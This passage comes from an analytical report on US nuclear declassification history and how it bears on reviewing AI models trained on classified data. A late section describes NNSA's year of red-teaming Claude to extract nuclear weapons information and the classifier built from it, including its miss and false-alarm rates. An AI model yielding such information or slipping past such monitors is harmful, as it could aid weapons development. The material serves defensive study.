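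The slowdown probably had several causes. DOE had already dealt with most of the review's proposals, and Congress required more checks from 1998 after nuclear secrets were found in released files. The public record is also thinner after that. DOE's *Openness Policy* page still offers the 2002 edition of the cumulative list and links to guidance reviews from 2012 and 2017. The 2022 review covered only NSI topics.

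### What a similar review could do for a model

Suppose a laboratory fine-tunes a model on reports containing 40 classified facts, and DOE later declassifies 15 of them. The model's ability to answer questions about those 15 would no longer be a reason to withhold it, but a reviewer would still have to consider the remaining 25.

The reviewer could not learn from the change in policy whether the weights retained any of the remaining 25. Narath's groups judged subjects such as tritium stocks and reactor designs, and did not have to decide whether a particular report or tape contained them. Reviewers at Hanford could read a page and see whether it still contained a secret under the new policy, but nobody can read a file of weights this way.

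The exception is a subject that DOE declassifies completely, as the review proposed for the Army's power reactors. If a laboratory trained a model only on reports about that program, and reviewers confirmed that the reports contained no other secrets, the model could not have learned any classified facts from them. The reviewers would still need to consider whether the model combined facts to reveal something new, but they would not need to search it for memorized secrets. Declassifying the reports first and training the model on the public versions would be simpler still.

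This would not work for a model trained on weapon designs. The review group concluded that there is "no such thing as an obsolete nuclear weapon design", and it left most design information secret even at a time when DOE's leaders strongly favored openness. It also kept existing weapons codes classified, along with data on materials that might reflect the results of secret experiments. A new review might release more, but there is little reason to expect it to clear a weapons laboratory's entire archive.

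AI could also change judgments about individual topics. The review group considered how long an adversary would need to discover a fact independently. If a widely available model could calculate a material's properties in an afternoon, keeping them secret would delay an adversary less, and DOE would have a stronger case for declassifying them. But the group also warned against releasing a fact merely because others might have found it, since official confirmation could remove their doubts. The same model would not help an adversary calculate a secret shipping date, so the case for protecting the date would not change.

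Even a favorable decision might come too late to be useful. DOE took more than five years from the start of the review to fully implement 45 declassifications, and a laboratory would probably replace its model several times in that period.

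## What page-by-page reviews found, missed and cost

A laboratory that can't wait for DOE to declassify secrets could try to train a model only on documents that contain no secrets. Reviewers would have to read each document to check. The government has reviewed nuclear records in bulk several times since the 1950s, and later checks give some idea of how many secrets the reviewers missed.

### The fast reviews of the 1970s

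The early reviews were fairly small. In a 1957 review, about 80 scientists, engineers and classification specialists went through 18,677 secret documents for the Atomic Energy Commission, according to Quist's *Security Classification of Information*. The Commission's own classification staff then checked their recommendations, and almost half of the documents became unclassified.

In 1971 the Commission began a much larger program. Newspapers had just published the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, and the Commission wanted to make sure it wasn't keeping documents classified unnecessarily. By the end of 1978, reviewers had gone through about 2.8 million documents and declassified about 1.5 million.

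The program required one review of each document instead of the usual two. Most reviewers were technical experts who did not necessarily know much about classification, and some of them declassified documents outside their own fields. At Los Alamos in early 1973, about 25 people reviewed 388,092 documents in 33 days. Even if they worked every day, each person reviewed an average of about 470 documents a day, or roughly one a minute over eight hours.

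In May 1978 someone without a security clearance found a report containing significant weapon design information in the open section of the Los Alamos library. DOE picked out about 2,000 declassified weapons reports by their titles, reviewed them again, and reclassified about 100. A year later the same person found another report there while looking for documents that might help in the *Progressive* case.

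Congress's audit agency, the General Accounting Office (GAO), found in *Erroneous Declassification of Nuclear Weapons Information* (1979) that one very sensitive document had been available to the public from July 1975 to May 1979, and that nobody had kept a record of who read or copied it. Another GAO report, *DOE's Erroneous Declassification of Nuclear Weapons Design Documents* (1979), reports that an expert who took part in the review called the declassification of one such document the most serious security breach since World War II.

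GAO also reported that about 6 percent of one group of rechecked documents should not have been declassified. The group came from about 30 boxes that Los Alamos had sent to the National Archives, where a historian had become worried about some of the contents. It wasn't a random sample, so the rate may have been different elsewhere. DOE estimated that 1 to 3 percent of the program's declassifications were wrong, or about 15,000 to 44,000 documents.

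Some mistakes involved no judgment about nuclear weapons. A 1979 search of the library's open shelves found 14 reports that still had clear secrecy markings. Clerks had apparently misshelved them.

DOE then restored the original protection to every document the program had declassified, pending another review. It began by re-reviewing about 36,000 documents and left the other 1.4 million for review as necessary. In 1993 it decided that these documents needed only one new review, because the 1970s review could count as the first. Quist doubts that the 1970s review should have counted, because so many of the original reviewers lacked the relevant expertise.

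### Nuclear secrets in other agencies' files

Agencies outside DOE made the next large batch of mistakes. In 1995 President Clinton signed Executive Order 12958, which set a deadline for automatically declassifying 25-year-old records. RD and FRD were exempt, but other agencies had some of both in their files. Government Executive's *Energy Department reports on releases of nuclear information* (2002) describes records from the 1950s to the 1970s that the State and Defense departments had declassified by mistake between 1995 and 1998.

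Many agencies tried to meet the deadline by declassifying whole file series (groups of related records) after reading only a sample. A small sample is likely to miss rare secrets. If five pages in a series of 100,000 contain RD and reviewers read 1,000 pages at random, they have about a 5 percent chance of seeing any of the five.

Some of the nuclear records that agencies released had clear RD or FRD markings that reviewers overlooked. Others had only NSI markings, or none at all, so a reviewer would have needed to recognize the information itself.

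In 1998 three senators complained of a "frenzied attempt" to meet the deadline. Congress responded that October with section 3161 of Public Law 105-261, which barred agencies from declassifying a record under the order until they had reviewed it page by page for RD and FRD. An agency could skip this review if it determined, under an approved plan, that the record was "highly unlikely" to contain either. The law also required DOE to report inadvertent releases to Congress.

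The 1998 law covered only file series that agencies had not yet reviewed. In 1999, Congress extended the protections to records that agencies had already found suitable for declassification, through section 3149 of Public Law 106-65. According to the Department of Energy, records already on open shelves stayed there while DOE checked them, and DOE withdrew only those that contained RD or FRD. Records still being processed had to pass a DOE check before the public could see them.

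These requirements are still law. Since December 2025 they have been in section 6232 of Title 10, next to the section on reviewing DOE's own documents. The U.S. Code's *Protection against inadvertent release of restricted data and formerly restricted data* now requires a report on inadvertent releases every even-numbered year. An agency could apply the page-by-page rule to a model's training documents, but not to its weight file, which has no pages.

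### What the audits counted

DOE expanded its team at the National Archives from 15 reviewers to 44 during 1999, and trained more than 860 officials from other agencies to recognize nuclear information. In its first report, the Department of Energy (1999) said that its audits had stopped the release of about 2,250 documents (about 22,500 pages) that other agencies had wrongly declassified.

The reports to Congress also counted secrets that had already reached the public. The first covered a small number of file series with known problems. The second covered a far larger collection and found very little. The Department of Energy's *Third Report on Inadvertent Releases of Restricted Data and Formerly Restricted Data* (2001) covered an even larger one, and many more reports followed. These are the figures from nine of them:

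| Report | Pages examined | Pages with RD or FRD | Pages found per million examined |
|---|---|---|---|
| DOE, 1st (1999) | 948,000 | 14,890 | 15,700 |
| DOE, 2nd (2000) | 52 million | about 40 | 0.8 |
| DOE, 3rd (2001) | 100 million | 840 | 8 |
| DOE, 4th (2001) | 28 million | 60 | 2 |
| DOE, 7th (2002) | 2 million | 94 | 47 |
| DOE, 12th (2003) | 1.28 million | 574 | 448 |
| DOE, 13th (2003) | 1.27 million | 175 | 138 |
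| DOE, 21st (2006) | 2.59 million | 9 | 3 |
| DOE, 25th (2007) | 4.03 million | 1,193 | 296 |

The first report's wording is ambiguous. Its figure of 14,890 pages may include pages without RD or FRD, so it may not be comparable with the later figures. The later reports distinguish the pages that contain RD or FRD from all the pages in the affected documents. In the third report, for example, the affected documents had 10,991 pages, of which 840 contained RD or FRD.

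The very low rates in some of the other reports are also misleading, because "examined" doesn't mean somebody read every page. At 200 pages a day, reading 100 million pages once would take more than 2,000 person-years. The Department of Energy's *Office of Nuclear and National Security Information Weekly Report* (2001) shows that reviewers had looked at 63.2 million of the 134 million pages in the collections they had surveyed. *Results of DoE reviews at NARA* (2001), which summarizes a May 2001 *Washington Post* article, quotes a DOE official who said that contractors had "sampled" about 200 million pages, looked more closely at 107 million, and set aside about 30 million for page-by-page review.

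Some of the later rates are probably higher because reviewers had turned to the collections that seemed most likely to contain secrets. The type of record also matters. The 21st report, which covered microfilm, listed only nine pages. The rates vary too much for any one row to represent the normal error rate of a declassification review.

Most of the secrets were about how the military handled weapons. Aftergood (2006) notes that old storage locations were the most common subject in the 19th report, as in earlier ones, although some design information had also been released. In the first report, DOE had compelling evidence in only one case that a researcher had obtained and used the classified information. The case concerned weapons deployed in a foreign country in the early 1950s. DOE still considered the releases serious, partly because official records can confirm what a foreign government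 already suspects.

By 2006 the audits had covered 204 million pages at a cost of nearly $22 million, and had found 2,766 documents containing classified information. The Federation of American Scientists quotes an estimate by William Burr of the National Security Archive, a private research group, that this came to about 9 cents a page, or almost $8,000 for each document found. (Dividing the two totals actually gives about 11 cents a page.)

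The audits were cheap mainly because reviewers did not read most of the pages closely. Close reading costs much more. Government Executive (1998) reported that the CIA spent $2 to $3 a page on labor when it tried to black out only the sensitive parts of documents. The National Research Council estimated that reviewing all 280 million of DOE's classified pages would cost $900 million, or just over $3 a page.

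The Federation of American Scientists' *Inadvertent Disclosures of DOE Classified Info Drop Sharply* (2006) suggested that nine pages in more than 2.5 million might be an acceptable result for a policy of managing risk. This is reasonable if the pages are about abandoned storage depots, but one page with a useful weapon design could do more harm than hundreds about depots. The number of pages alone is therefore not enough to judge whether a review was good enough.

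### Errors that an audit can't count

An audit finds only the errors that the second reviewer recognizes. Suppose a collection contains 100 secrets and two reviewers each catch 90. If their mistakes are unrelated, the second reviewer will probably catch nine of the ten that the first missed. But if all ten depend on a technical inference that neither reviewer can make, the second reviewer will find none of them.

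Reviewers often have similar blind spots. Quist explains that authors sometimes include RD that their subject doesn't require, such as a detail about weapon design in a report on reactors. A reviewer who knows about reactors may not notice it. Other secrets emerge only from subtle inferences or associations that a very knowledgeable reader would recognize. He concludes that a large review cannot be perfect except under unusual circumstances and at great expense.

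Reviewers can also disagree about what they have noticed. The National Research Council heard anecdotes of officials reaching "startlingly different conclusions" when they applied the same guidance to a document. If that happens often, some of the errors an audit counts may be differences of opinion, and another auditor might have counted differently.

Audit results also depend on how auditors choose documents. For some of its checks, DOE chose records at random within each file series, but examined more of them if the subject or agency was more closely connected with nuclear weapons. That is a sensible way to find secrets, but the results don't represent government records as a whole. When GAO examined DOE's checks of its own classification decisions in 2006, it recommended choosing documents more randomly and disclosing how inspectors had chosen them.

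The audits of released records also don't measure overclassification. An agency that released nothing would have no inadvertent releases, however many harmless documents it withheld. In a separate 2006 study of the Defense Department, GAO questioned the classification decisions for 29 documents, or 26 percent of its sample, according to the Federation of American Scientists. Most of its questions were about inconsistent treatment of similar information within a document, or about whether the marked information met the criteria for classification. Not all 29 documents were necessarily overclassified, but the share is far higher than any rate in DOE's audits.

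### Backlogs and reading speeds

In fiscal year 2000, DOE reviewed about 2.5 million pages and found that 1.8 million could be unclassified. Reviewing the 280 million classified pages that DOE thought it had in 1995 would have taken about 110 years at that pace. DOE was also still creating about 600,000 new classified pages a year.

The National Research Council heard in 1994 that the backlog was growing, but Curtis (1996), in *Analysis of Declassification Efforts*, told Congress as acting Secretary of Energy that it was shrinking. DOE's later figures also show more pages leaving the system than entering it in every year since 1994, but they include pages that reviewers merely confirmed as unclassified. Those pages may never have been secret, so counting them makes progress look faster.

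In 2000, DOE's headquarters classification office received 110 new Freedom of Information Act requests for classified records and answered 92. The office blamed the growing backlog of these requests on a rise in urgent reviews, such as those for litigation and Congress.

Reviewers could work quickly when they had to. In January 2001 a team of eight reviewed a compact disc of about 5,000 pages for the incoming administration in a few hours, or about 625 pages each. The disc held mostly briefings, planning papers, treaties and reports by other government bodies. Weapon design reports would presumably have taken much longer.

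The National Archives later had a backlog of nearly 400 million pages from across the government. The original agencies had already reviewed them, but every other agency whose information might be in them also had to approve their release. INFOdocket's *National Archives Works on Declassifying Massive Backlog of Documents* (2011) reports that the agencies agreed to examine a small sample of each series together. If the sample showed that the earlier review was good, they could accept that review for the rest of the series. By the end of 2010 reviewers had processed 83 million pages, according to the Federation of American Scientists, but only 12 million, or 14 percent, had become public. These figures are too old to show the size of the backlog today.

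### Reviewing two million pages of training data

Suppose a weapons laboratory wants to fine-tune a model on two million pages of old reports, and decides to clear every page first. The National Research Council learned that an experienced declassifier could review about 200 pages a day. It assumed that a second reviewer could work twice as fast and that each person worked 240 days a year. At those rates, the laboratory would need

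$$\frac{2{,}000{,}000}{200 \times 240} + \frac{2{,}000{,}000}{400 \times 240} \approx 41.7 + 20.8 = 62.5 \text{ person-years}$$

A team of ten would take more than six years, and a team of 44, the size of DOE's group at the National Archives in 1999, would take about 17 months. The review would cost $6.25 million at the council's 1995 figure of $100,000 per employee per year. A weapons laboratory could probably afford that for an important model, but it might have more trouble finding enough qualified reviewers because others would be waiting for them too.

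The laboratory could save time by copying the 1973 review at Los Alamos. If the documents averaged ten pages, as in the batch that DOE stopped in 1999, that review's pace of 470 documents a day would be 4,700 pages a day, and one reviewer could finish in less than two years. But if 1 to 3 percent of the declassifications were wrong, as DOE estimated for the 1970s program, then out of 200,000 cleared documents, 2,000 to 6,000 should have stayed classified.

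It is harder to predict how many secrets a careful review would miss. The number depends on how many pages contain secrets in the first place:

$$\text{secret pages missed} = \text{total pages} \times \text{share with secrets} \times \text{share of those missed}$$

Less than 1 percent of the old NSI pages that DOE reviewed in its own files in fiscal year 2000 contained RD or FRD. If 1 percent of the training set's two million pages contained such information and reviewers missed one in every hundred of those, 200 would get through. In an archive of weapons reports of the same size, perhaps half the pages would contain secrets, and the same miss rate would let 10,000 through. The low rates in DOE's audits of State and Defense department records therefore don't apply to a weapons laboratory's archive.

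The laboratory could reduce the work by sorting the documents first. The National Research Council suggested separating documents by how likely they were to contain classified information, perhaps with software, and using one reviewer instead of two for the least risky group. It rejected declassifying large groups of documents without individual review. Unlike an archive, the laboratory can also leave a doubtful document out of the training set without deciding whether it is classified.

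Mistakes would be harder to correct in a model, however. When DOE found a secret in a box on an open shelf, it could remove the document, although somebody might already have copied it. If a laboratory found a secret page in a model's training set, deleting the page wouldn't undo its effect on the trained weights. The laboratory might have to retrain the model without it. If it had already published the weights, it couldn't recall downloaded copies.

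### What clean pages leave open

Even after a perfect page-by-page review, a model trained only on unclassified pages may be able to combine facts from separate documents into a secret. A reviewer who read only one of those documents would have no reason to remove anything.

The Department of Energy warned in 1999 that small pieces of released information could help foreign intelligence services assemble a larger picture. Those services would first have to find the relevant pages among millions. A model trained on all the pages might make some of the connections easier to find, although it won't necessarily combine two facts it was trained on.

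Reviewers couldn't check every combination of documents themselves. If the two million pages made up 200,000 documents, there would be about 20 billion pairs. A reviewer comparing one pair a second for eight hours a day would need almost 2,900 working years to finish, and some secrets might be revealed only by combining three or more documents.

Reviewers could make the search for classified combinations manageable by grouping documents by subject and looking for the combinations that classification guides already list. This would probably catch many of them. It would not help much with combinations that nobody had thought to put in a guide, or with a collection that was classified because it was so complete. For RD, the Director of the Office of Classification would have to decide those cases by judging what all the documents revealed together.

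## Reviews of computer codes and data tables

Page-by-page review depends on documents that a person can read. DOE also classifies tables of physical data, which may contain only numbers, and computer codes that simulate weapons. Both hold knowledge about weapons as numbers or instructions, so DOE's decisions about them are the closest precedents for reviewing a file of neural network weights.

### The published list of decisions

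Many of these decisions appear in the Department of Energy's *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions 1946 to the Present* (2001), the seventh edition of a cumulative list. Each entry gives the year and, where possible, the original wording. DOE often released only part of a subject, so the list has many exceptions, which are in italics. A notice at the front forbids using the list to declassify documents, but the overview allows trained declassifiers to do so only if no other guidance exists and an entry clearly covers the information.

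DOE compiled an eighth edition in January 2002 but marked it "Official Use Only". The Federation of American Scientists' *Restricted Data Declassification Decisions, 1946-2002* reports that this edition was the last in the series and that DOE released it after the federation filed a Freedom of Information Act request. The federation's *Department of Energy Declassification Decisions* collects separate memos on some later decisions.

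### Computing methods and weapon codes

General methods of computation were among the first things the government declassified. From 1946, scientists could publish ways of calculating how shock waves travel or how materials respond to pressure, as long as their examples came from declassified subjects. A 1948 decision declassified all pure and applied mathematics, including computational methods, except work that revealed information classified for another reason.

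DOE released much less about weapon design codes. In 1983 it declassified the fact that weapon designers use multidimensional codes that simulate the movement of matter and radiation together, but not the codes themselves. Under guidance from about the mid-1990s, the names of the codes were unclassified, but every other description of them was classified.

The same guidance classified the fact that an otherwise unclassified code was used or useful for weapon design. A laboratory could therefore reveal a secret by announcing what it used such a code for, even if a reviewer had found nothing classified in the code itself. A similar problem could arise with a public AI model if its usefulness for a particular weapons task were secret.

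### Drawing a line through a data table

An equation of state describes how a material's pressure, density and temperature are related. Part 1045 generally presumes that equations of state and certain other material properties are RD when they describe a material under the conditions of a nuclear explosion.

The list shows that DOE and its predecessor declassified the subject in stages. A 1967 decision declassified studies of all elements, except under conditions that would reveal classified information. In 1983 DOE declassified all figures calculated from theoretical models for lighter elements. For heavier elements, it declassified only the calculated figures at pressures where they were not useful for designing weapons.

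The 1983 line separates classified rows from unclassified rows within the same table. Each row gives an element and a pressure, so a reviewer can compare them with the guide, delete the classified rows and publish the rest without knowing how a physicist calculated the figures.

A later decision made the check even simpler. In the Department of Energy's *Declassification Determination* (2006), DOE released equation-of-state data for one family of compounds at any pressure. The Office of Classification issued a bulletin marking these data "U" and planned to add it to the joint DOE and Defense Department guide on weapon science. A classifier then needed to identify only the compound. (The bulletin dates the decision to March 2006, but the Federation of American Scientists lists it under March 2005.)

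DOE has applied similar limits to experiments. In 1998 it declassified certain shock experiments, provided that scientists did not use classified material properties to design them and the experiments did not push a material into conditions where its properties were classified.

A neural network's weights aren't arranged in rows, but one kind of network can be used much like a data table. If a laboratory trained a small network to predict a material's pressure from its density and temperature, a physicist could enter any density and temperature and get a predicted pressure. DOE could then compare the network's answers with its existing guide topics.

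Removing classified information from a network would still be harder than deleting rows from a table. The laboratory would probably have to train a new network on the unclassified figures alone. Even that network would produce a number if someone entered classified conditions, and reviewers would have to judge whether the number was accurate enough to reveal anything.

### Results from a fusion code

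In inertial confinement fusion, lasers or other beams compress a tiny fuel target until atoms in it fuse. Some of the physics is also relevant to thermonuclear weapons, so DOE released information about inertial confinement more slowly than information about magnetic fusion, which holds hot fuel in place with magnetic fields. In 1955 the government acknowledged little more than its interest in magnetic fusion, but by 1959 it had declassified the whole program.

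In 1972 the government released the results of some two-dimensional calculations of laser heating for inertial fusion, but only for flat slabs of material that the laser did not compress. In 1974 it added two- and three-dimensional calculations for fuel pellets. Significant parts of Lawrence Livermore's experiments and models stayed secret for another two decades, according to Physics Today's *Veil of Secrecy Is Lifted from Parts of Livermore's Laser Fusion Program* (1994). DOE declassified some of them in December 1993 as part of O'Leary's openness initiative, and noted that researchers in other countries were already publishing their own work.

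A more recent decision treats a code's results separately from the code. LASNEX is a code that simulates inertial fusion targets. In *Declassification Determination*, Matthew Moury, then head of EHSS, declassified all of its output for unclassified targets, "other than data classified by other topics." The Federation of American Scientists dates the decision to April 4, 2018. DOE declassified certain equations of state the same day, along with a third subject whose name it deleted from the public record.

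The LASNEX decision did not release the code itself. It also did not cover classified targets, or unclassified targets whose output contained information that another guide topic protected. A reviewer therefore has to check the target and the output, but not how LASNEX produced the output.

Results can be sensitive because they may reveal the data behind them. Suppose a courier company's website calculates postage from a private table of rates. Each quote reveals one price, so someone who requests thousands of quotes for different weights and distances could reconstruct most of the table. Similarly, someone with unlimited use of a simulation code might work out parts of a secret data library inside it. Publishing selected results is therefore safer for a laboratory than publishing the program with the library included.

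DOE could treat a model the same way, by declassifying its answers on certain subjects and keeping its weights classified, although this would not help a laboratory that wanted to publish the model. This approach would be harder to apply than the LASNEX decision. A fusion scientist specifies the target before running the code, so a reviewer can confirm that the target is unclassified. A language model might answer a harmless question about waste storage with a secret production figure, so a reviewer could not rely on the subject of the question to judge whether the answer was classified.

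### Separating the code from its data

A laboratory can often publish a simulation code without publishing its secrets, just as a company can sell tax software to anyone without revealing its customers' incomes. The tax program contains the arithmetic, while a separate table contains this year's tax rates and each customer's return contains that person's income.

A physics simulation can have the same structure. The source code contains the instructions for solving the equations, and a data library contains the properties of materials. An input file, often called an input deck, describes the object being simulated. For a weapons code, this file can amount to an electronic blueprint with exact dimensions. A laboratory could distribute an unclassified code with an unclassified library, then run the same code with a secret library on its classified network.

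The mid-1990s guidance allowed this kind of separation. A code developed for an unclassified program was unclassified, as were its results, if they did not reveal classified design information or material properties. If a programmer copied secret material properties into the source code, the code would become classified.

Weapons codes are harder to separate because their source code may contain more than general methods. Designers compare a code's predictions with the results of nuclear tests, and a programmer might adjust a constant to make the two agree, so the constant could reveal something about the test. A specialist can look for such constants because each has a place in the source code and often a name or an explanatory comment. The specialist can also change one, run the program again and see which results change.

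In 1998 DOE declassified hypothetical values for weapon parameters whose real values are normally secret, as long as the people choosing them followed "well defined constraints". DOE's list doesn't give the constraints, but they presumably prevent anyone from working out the real values from the hypothetical ones. A laboratory could use hypothetical values to demonstrate a code to people who aren't allowed to see the real data.

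The results still need their own review. An unclassified code can produce secret results if an engineer gives it the dimensions of a real weapon. A code that uses secret data can produce an unclassified result if a reader can't work out anything classified from that result. Reviewers therefore need to know which library and input file the code used, as well as what the printout contains.

### Sigma 18 and its abolition

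In 2011 the Department of Energy created Sigma 18, an additional access category that covered complete weapon designs and weapon design codes for 15 years. DOE defined it as information that would allow, or greatly help, another country or group to build a credible weapon based on a proven US design, with little research or no nuclear testing. DOE evidently thought a code could be about as useful for this as a full set of drawings. The category resembled Sigma 16, which DOE and the Defense Department had proposed in 2000 but the 2011 order lists as unused.

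Sigma 18 changed little inside the weapons complex. DOE presumed that staff there with a Q clearance, the higher of its two clearances, were authorized to see the information if their work required it. Outsiders, such as Defense Department employees, needed formal approval, which lasted no more than a year. Files on a site's classified network did not need a Sigma 18 marking until somebody printed them or sent them elsewhere.

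The Sigma 18 category was always separate from classification. A complete design could consist of several documents that together contained enough detail for someone to copy a weapon. If an engineer separated them, the documents no longer needed the marking, but each kept its original classification.

Order 452.8A abolished Sigma 18 on August 5, 2026. The Department of Energy gave no reason in the order. The order did not declassify any weapon design or code. Declassification requires the head of EHSS to determine that publication poses no undue risk, as Moury did for the LASNEX results, and the order contains no such determination. The codes are still RD, and people still need a clearance and a need to know to see them.

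Abolishing Sigma 18 probably makes access easier for some people outside DOE. A Defense Department employee with a Top Secret clearance no longer needs Sigma 18 approval to see a weapon design code, but still needs briefings on nuclear information. The order's ban on putting Sigma data on SIPRNet also no longer automatically applies to weapon design codes, although the order's general network rules still do.

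The obsolete marking "Sigma 18" may cause some confusion when a laboratory collects training data. Staff don't have to re-mark an unmodified file when they open it, so files that are still classified could carry the old marking for years to come.

A model trained on complete designs or weapon codes might well have met the definition of Sigma 18, which depended on what the information would let someone do. The remaining Sigma categories are narrower and would cover such a model only if it contained information on improvised nuclear devices or on the controls that prevent unauthorized use of a weapon.

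### Comparing a code with a model

A language model also has parts that correspond to those of a simulation:

| Part of a simulation | What it may contain | Closest part of a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | Methods, and constants adjusted to match tests | The program that runs the network |
| Data library | Properties of materials | The weights |
| Input file | Dimensions and materials of a weapon | The prompt |
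| Results | Anything a reader can work out from them | The answers |

A laboratory can separate a model's program from its data, but this doesn't help a reviewer much, because the program is usually ordinary software that anyone can download and nearly everything the model learned is in the weights. A specialist can find the part of a simulation that deals with a particular metal because its data library is organized by material and its source code by task, but a model's weights have no such organization.

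Documentation is also less useful for reviewing a model than for reviewing a code. A code's manual can explain why a constant has a certain value, and the programmer may remember choosing it, but nobody chooses the individual weights of a large network. A laboratory can record the training documents and settings, but those records wouldn't show which weights store a particular fact.

A laboratory could restore some of the separation by storing what the model learns in fine-tuning as a separate module. In one common method, the original weights stay fixed while training produces two much smaller grids of numbers, $A$ and $B$. The model multiplies the grids together and adds the result to the original weights:

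$$W_{\text{used}} = W_{\text{original}} + BA$$

If $W_{\text{original}}$ is a 4,096 by 4,096 grid, it has about 16.8 million weights. If $B$ is 4,096 by 8 and $A$ is 8 by 4,096, together they have 65,536 numbers, about 0.4 percent as many.

Suppose a laboratory uses this method to fine-tune a public model on secret reports. The original weights don't change, and the module contains everything the model learned from the reports, so the module resembles a classified data library. If someone combines the weights and the module into one file, that file needs the same protection as the module.

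The module itself is no easier to review than other weights. If the laboratory trains it on both waste reports and weapon design reports, nobody can sort its 65,536 numbers into one group for waste and another for weapons. The laboratory would have to separate the reports before training and use one module for the unclassified reports and another for the classified ones. It should also train the unclassified module first, without the classified one attached. Otherwise, the classified module would affect the model's errors during training, and those errors determine how the unclassified module is adjusted, so the unclassified module might reflect some of the classified data.

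## What testing a model's answers can tell a reviewer

A reviewer who can't read a model's weights can still question the model and read its answers. This test can miss a secret if the questions never bring it out or if nobody recognizes it in an answer. A thorough test would produce many thousands of answers, so a laboratory would want software to do at least some of the checking. DOE has wanted similar software to review documents since the 1990s.

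### Software for reviewing documents

The National Research Council's *Declassifying Documents* (1995) described DOE's line-by-line review as labor-intensive and poorly suited to large volumes. About 200 people in the department could declassify documents at the time, and DOE wanted more than 300. It also paid George Washington University to study how computers could help. The Declassification Productivity Research Center's *Performance Report* (1996) described a prototype redaction program that encoded the general forms of rules instead of the rules themselves. The designers hoped this would make the program easier to maintain when procedures changed.

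According to Nextgov's *DOE designs system for secret documents* (1998), DOE soon became more ambitious and ultimately wanted to replace human reviewers with software that could learn to make classification decisions. But the university's center still said on its website that a full manual review by two trained people was "the best and only reliable means" of deciding whether a document had to stay secret.

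Nextgov's *Disclosure fears threaten to slow files' release* (1998) reports that in July 1998 DOE gave DynMeridian a five-year contract, worth up to $6.8 million, for a system that would start with proven commercial components and add artificial intelligence later. A DOE spokeswoman said the research on artificial intelligence wasn't ready for real use. A National Archives official knew of only one system that used artificial intelligence, a Navy program that screened messages with a fixed format. The program could remove sensitive information because that information appeared in the same place in every message, which isn't true of weapons reports.

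DOE was still developing the software two years later, according to Government Executive's *Assault on the Mountain* (2000). It seems to have eventually built something more modest. A catalog entry for DOE's *Declassification Mission Application Server (DMAS)*, last modified in 2014, lists programs for reviewing documents on screen, looking up guidance and tracking requests. These programs help human reviewers but don't replace them, and DOE headquarters still had 180 certified declassifiers in 2022.

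The State Department has gone further, though its records are easier to review. Diplomatic cables have a consistent format, and the department had years of past decisions to train a program on. The American Historical Association (2023) published an account of the project by Jeffery Charlston, who runs the division responsible for the reviews. Data scientists trained the program on human decisions about cables from 1995 and 1996, then tested it on cables from 1997 that people had also reviewed. The program could recommend releasing a cable, recommend keeping it classified, or leave it undecided.

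In the test, 99.29 percent of the model's decisions to release a cable were correct, so about one in 140 was wrong. Only 81.43 percent of its decisions to keep a cable classified were correct. The department had deliberately made the model overprotective because people would check every cable it marked for withholding.

Staff then reviewed a sample of the 1998 cables, retrained the program on the results, and ran it on the whole year. It took 20 minutes:

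| Program's decision | Cables from 1998 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Release | 72,891 | 60% |
| Keep classified | 1,427 | 1% |
| Undecided | 47,218 | 39% |

If the error rate was the same as in the test, about 520 of the cables in the first row should have stayed classified. People were still checking the results when Charlston wrote. The State Department's *AI Pilot Results* (2024) reported that by June 2024 software had reviewed 450,000 cables and reduced the volume that people had to review by 80 percent. Human reviewers continued to check the software's work and to read the cables for which its results were uncertain.

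These results are impressive for cables, but they probably wouldn't apply to a weapons model's answers. The test compared the program with human reviewers, so releasing a cable would count as correct even if it allowed an inference that the reviewers consistently missed. Most of the undecided cables had ambiguous content or another agency's information, and technical answers about weapons would often be ambiguous too. DOE also requires a declassifier to cite the guide behind each decision. A program that compares a text with past decisions can give a recommendation and a level of confidence, but it can't necessarily name the guide topic that applies.

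DOE could train a similar program on guide topics and past reviews of weapons reports. The program would be a neural network or other model trained on RD, so DOE would have to keep it on a classified network, but could still use it to test another model there.

### The classifier built by Anthropic and NNSA

NNSA has already helped build a program that checks AI conversations about nuclear weapons. In a secure environment, its staff spent a year red teaming Claude, a chatbot made by the AI company Anthropic, which meant trying to get dangerous nuclear information out of it. NNSA then gave Anthropic a list of signs that distinguish worrying conversations about weapons from harmless ones about energy, medicine or policy. It prepared the list at a classification level that allowed it to share the list with Anthropic's staff.

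Anthropic used the list to build a classifier, a program that sorts text into categories, as a spam filter does. To avoid exposing customers' conversations, the company tested the classifier on artificial ones. FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk* reports that there were more than 300 prompts. NNSA confirmed which were harmful, and Anthropic refined the classifier over repeated rounds. The classifier detected 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts with no false alarms, and 96.2 percent of all its labels were correct.

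These figures reveal roughly what was in the test. Since there were no false alarms, every mistake was a harmful prompt that the classifier missed. The share of prompts that were harmful must therefore have been about

$$\frac{1-0.962}{1-0.948} = \frac{0.038}{0.052} \approx 0.73$$

If there were 300 prompts, about 220 were harmful and 80 were harmless, and the classifier missed about 11 of the harmful ones. Eighty harmless prompts are too few to show that false alarms are very rare. A classifier that wrongly flags 3.7 percent of harmless prompts would still raise no false alarms in a test of 80 about one time in 20.

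Anthropic found false alarms when it used the classifier on real conversations. When nuclear weapons in the Middle East were in the news, it flagged some people who were only discussing the news. A second program, which summarizes several flagged conversations together, correctly identified these as harmless. The classifier also caught some of Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. That is encouraging, but they were using deliberately worrying prompts, which should be the easiest to catch.

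This classifier looks for conversations that might help someone develop a weapon. A DOE reviewer would need a different program, one that looks for RD. A statement is RD because of the information in it, regardless of why someone asked for it. If someone asks for bomb instructions and the model replies with declassified physics, the classifier should flag the conversation even though the answer contains no RD. If a historian asks how a plant stored its waste and the model mentions a secret production rate, the conversation looks harmless, but the answer is classified. A program would need the secret values to recognize the second case, and NNSA's list presumably left them out.

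The future of the partnership is also uncertain. In March, Salem (2026) reported in *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* that President Trump had ordered federal agencies to stop working with Anthropic's technology. The method doesn't depend on Claude, so DOE could apply it with another company or on its own.

### Getting a model to repeat its training data

A reviewer can recognize a secret in a model's answers only if the model produces it during the test. Researchers study what models will reproduce by trying to extract text that they know or suspect was in the training data. *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search* (2026) describes the usual experiment, in which researchers give the model 50 tokens (words or word fragments) from a document and check whether it continues with the next 50.

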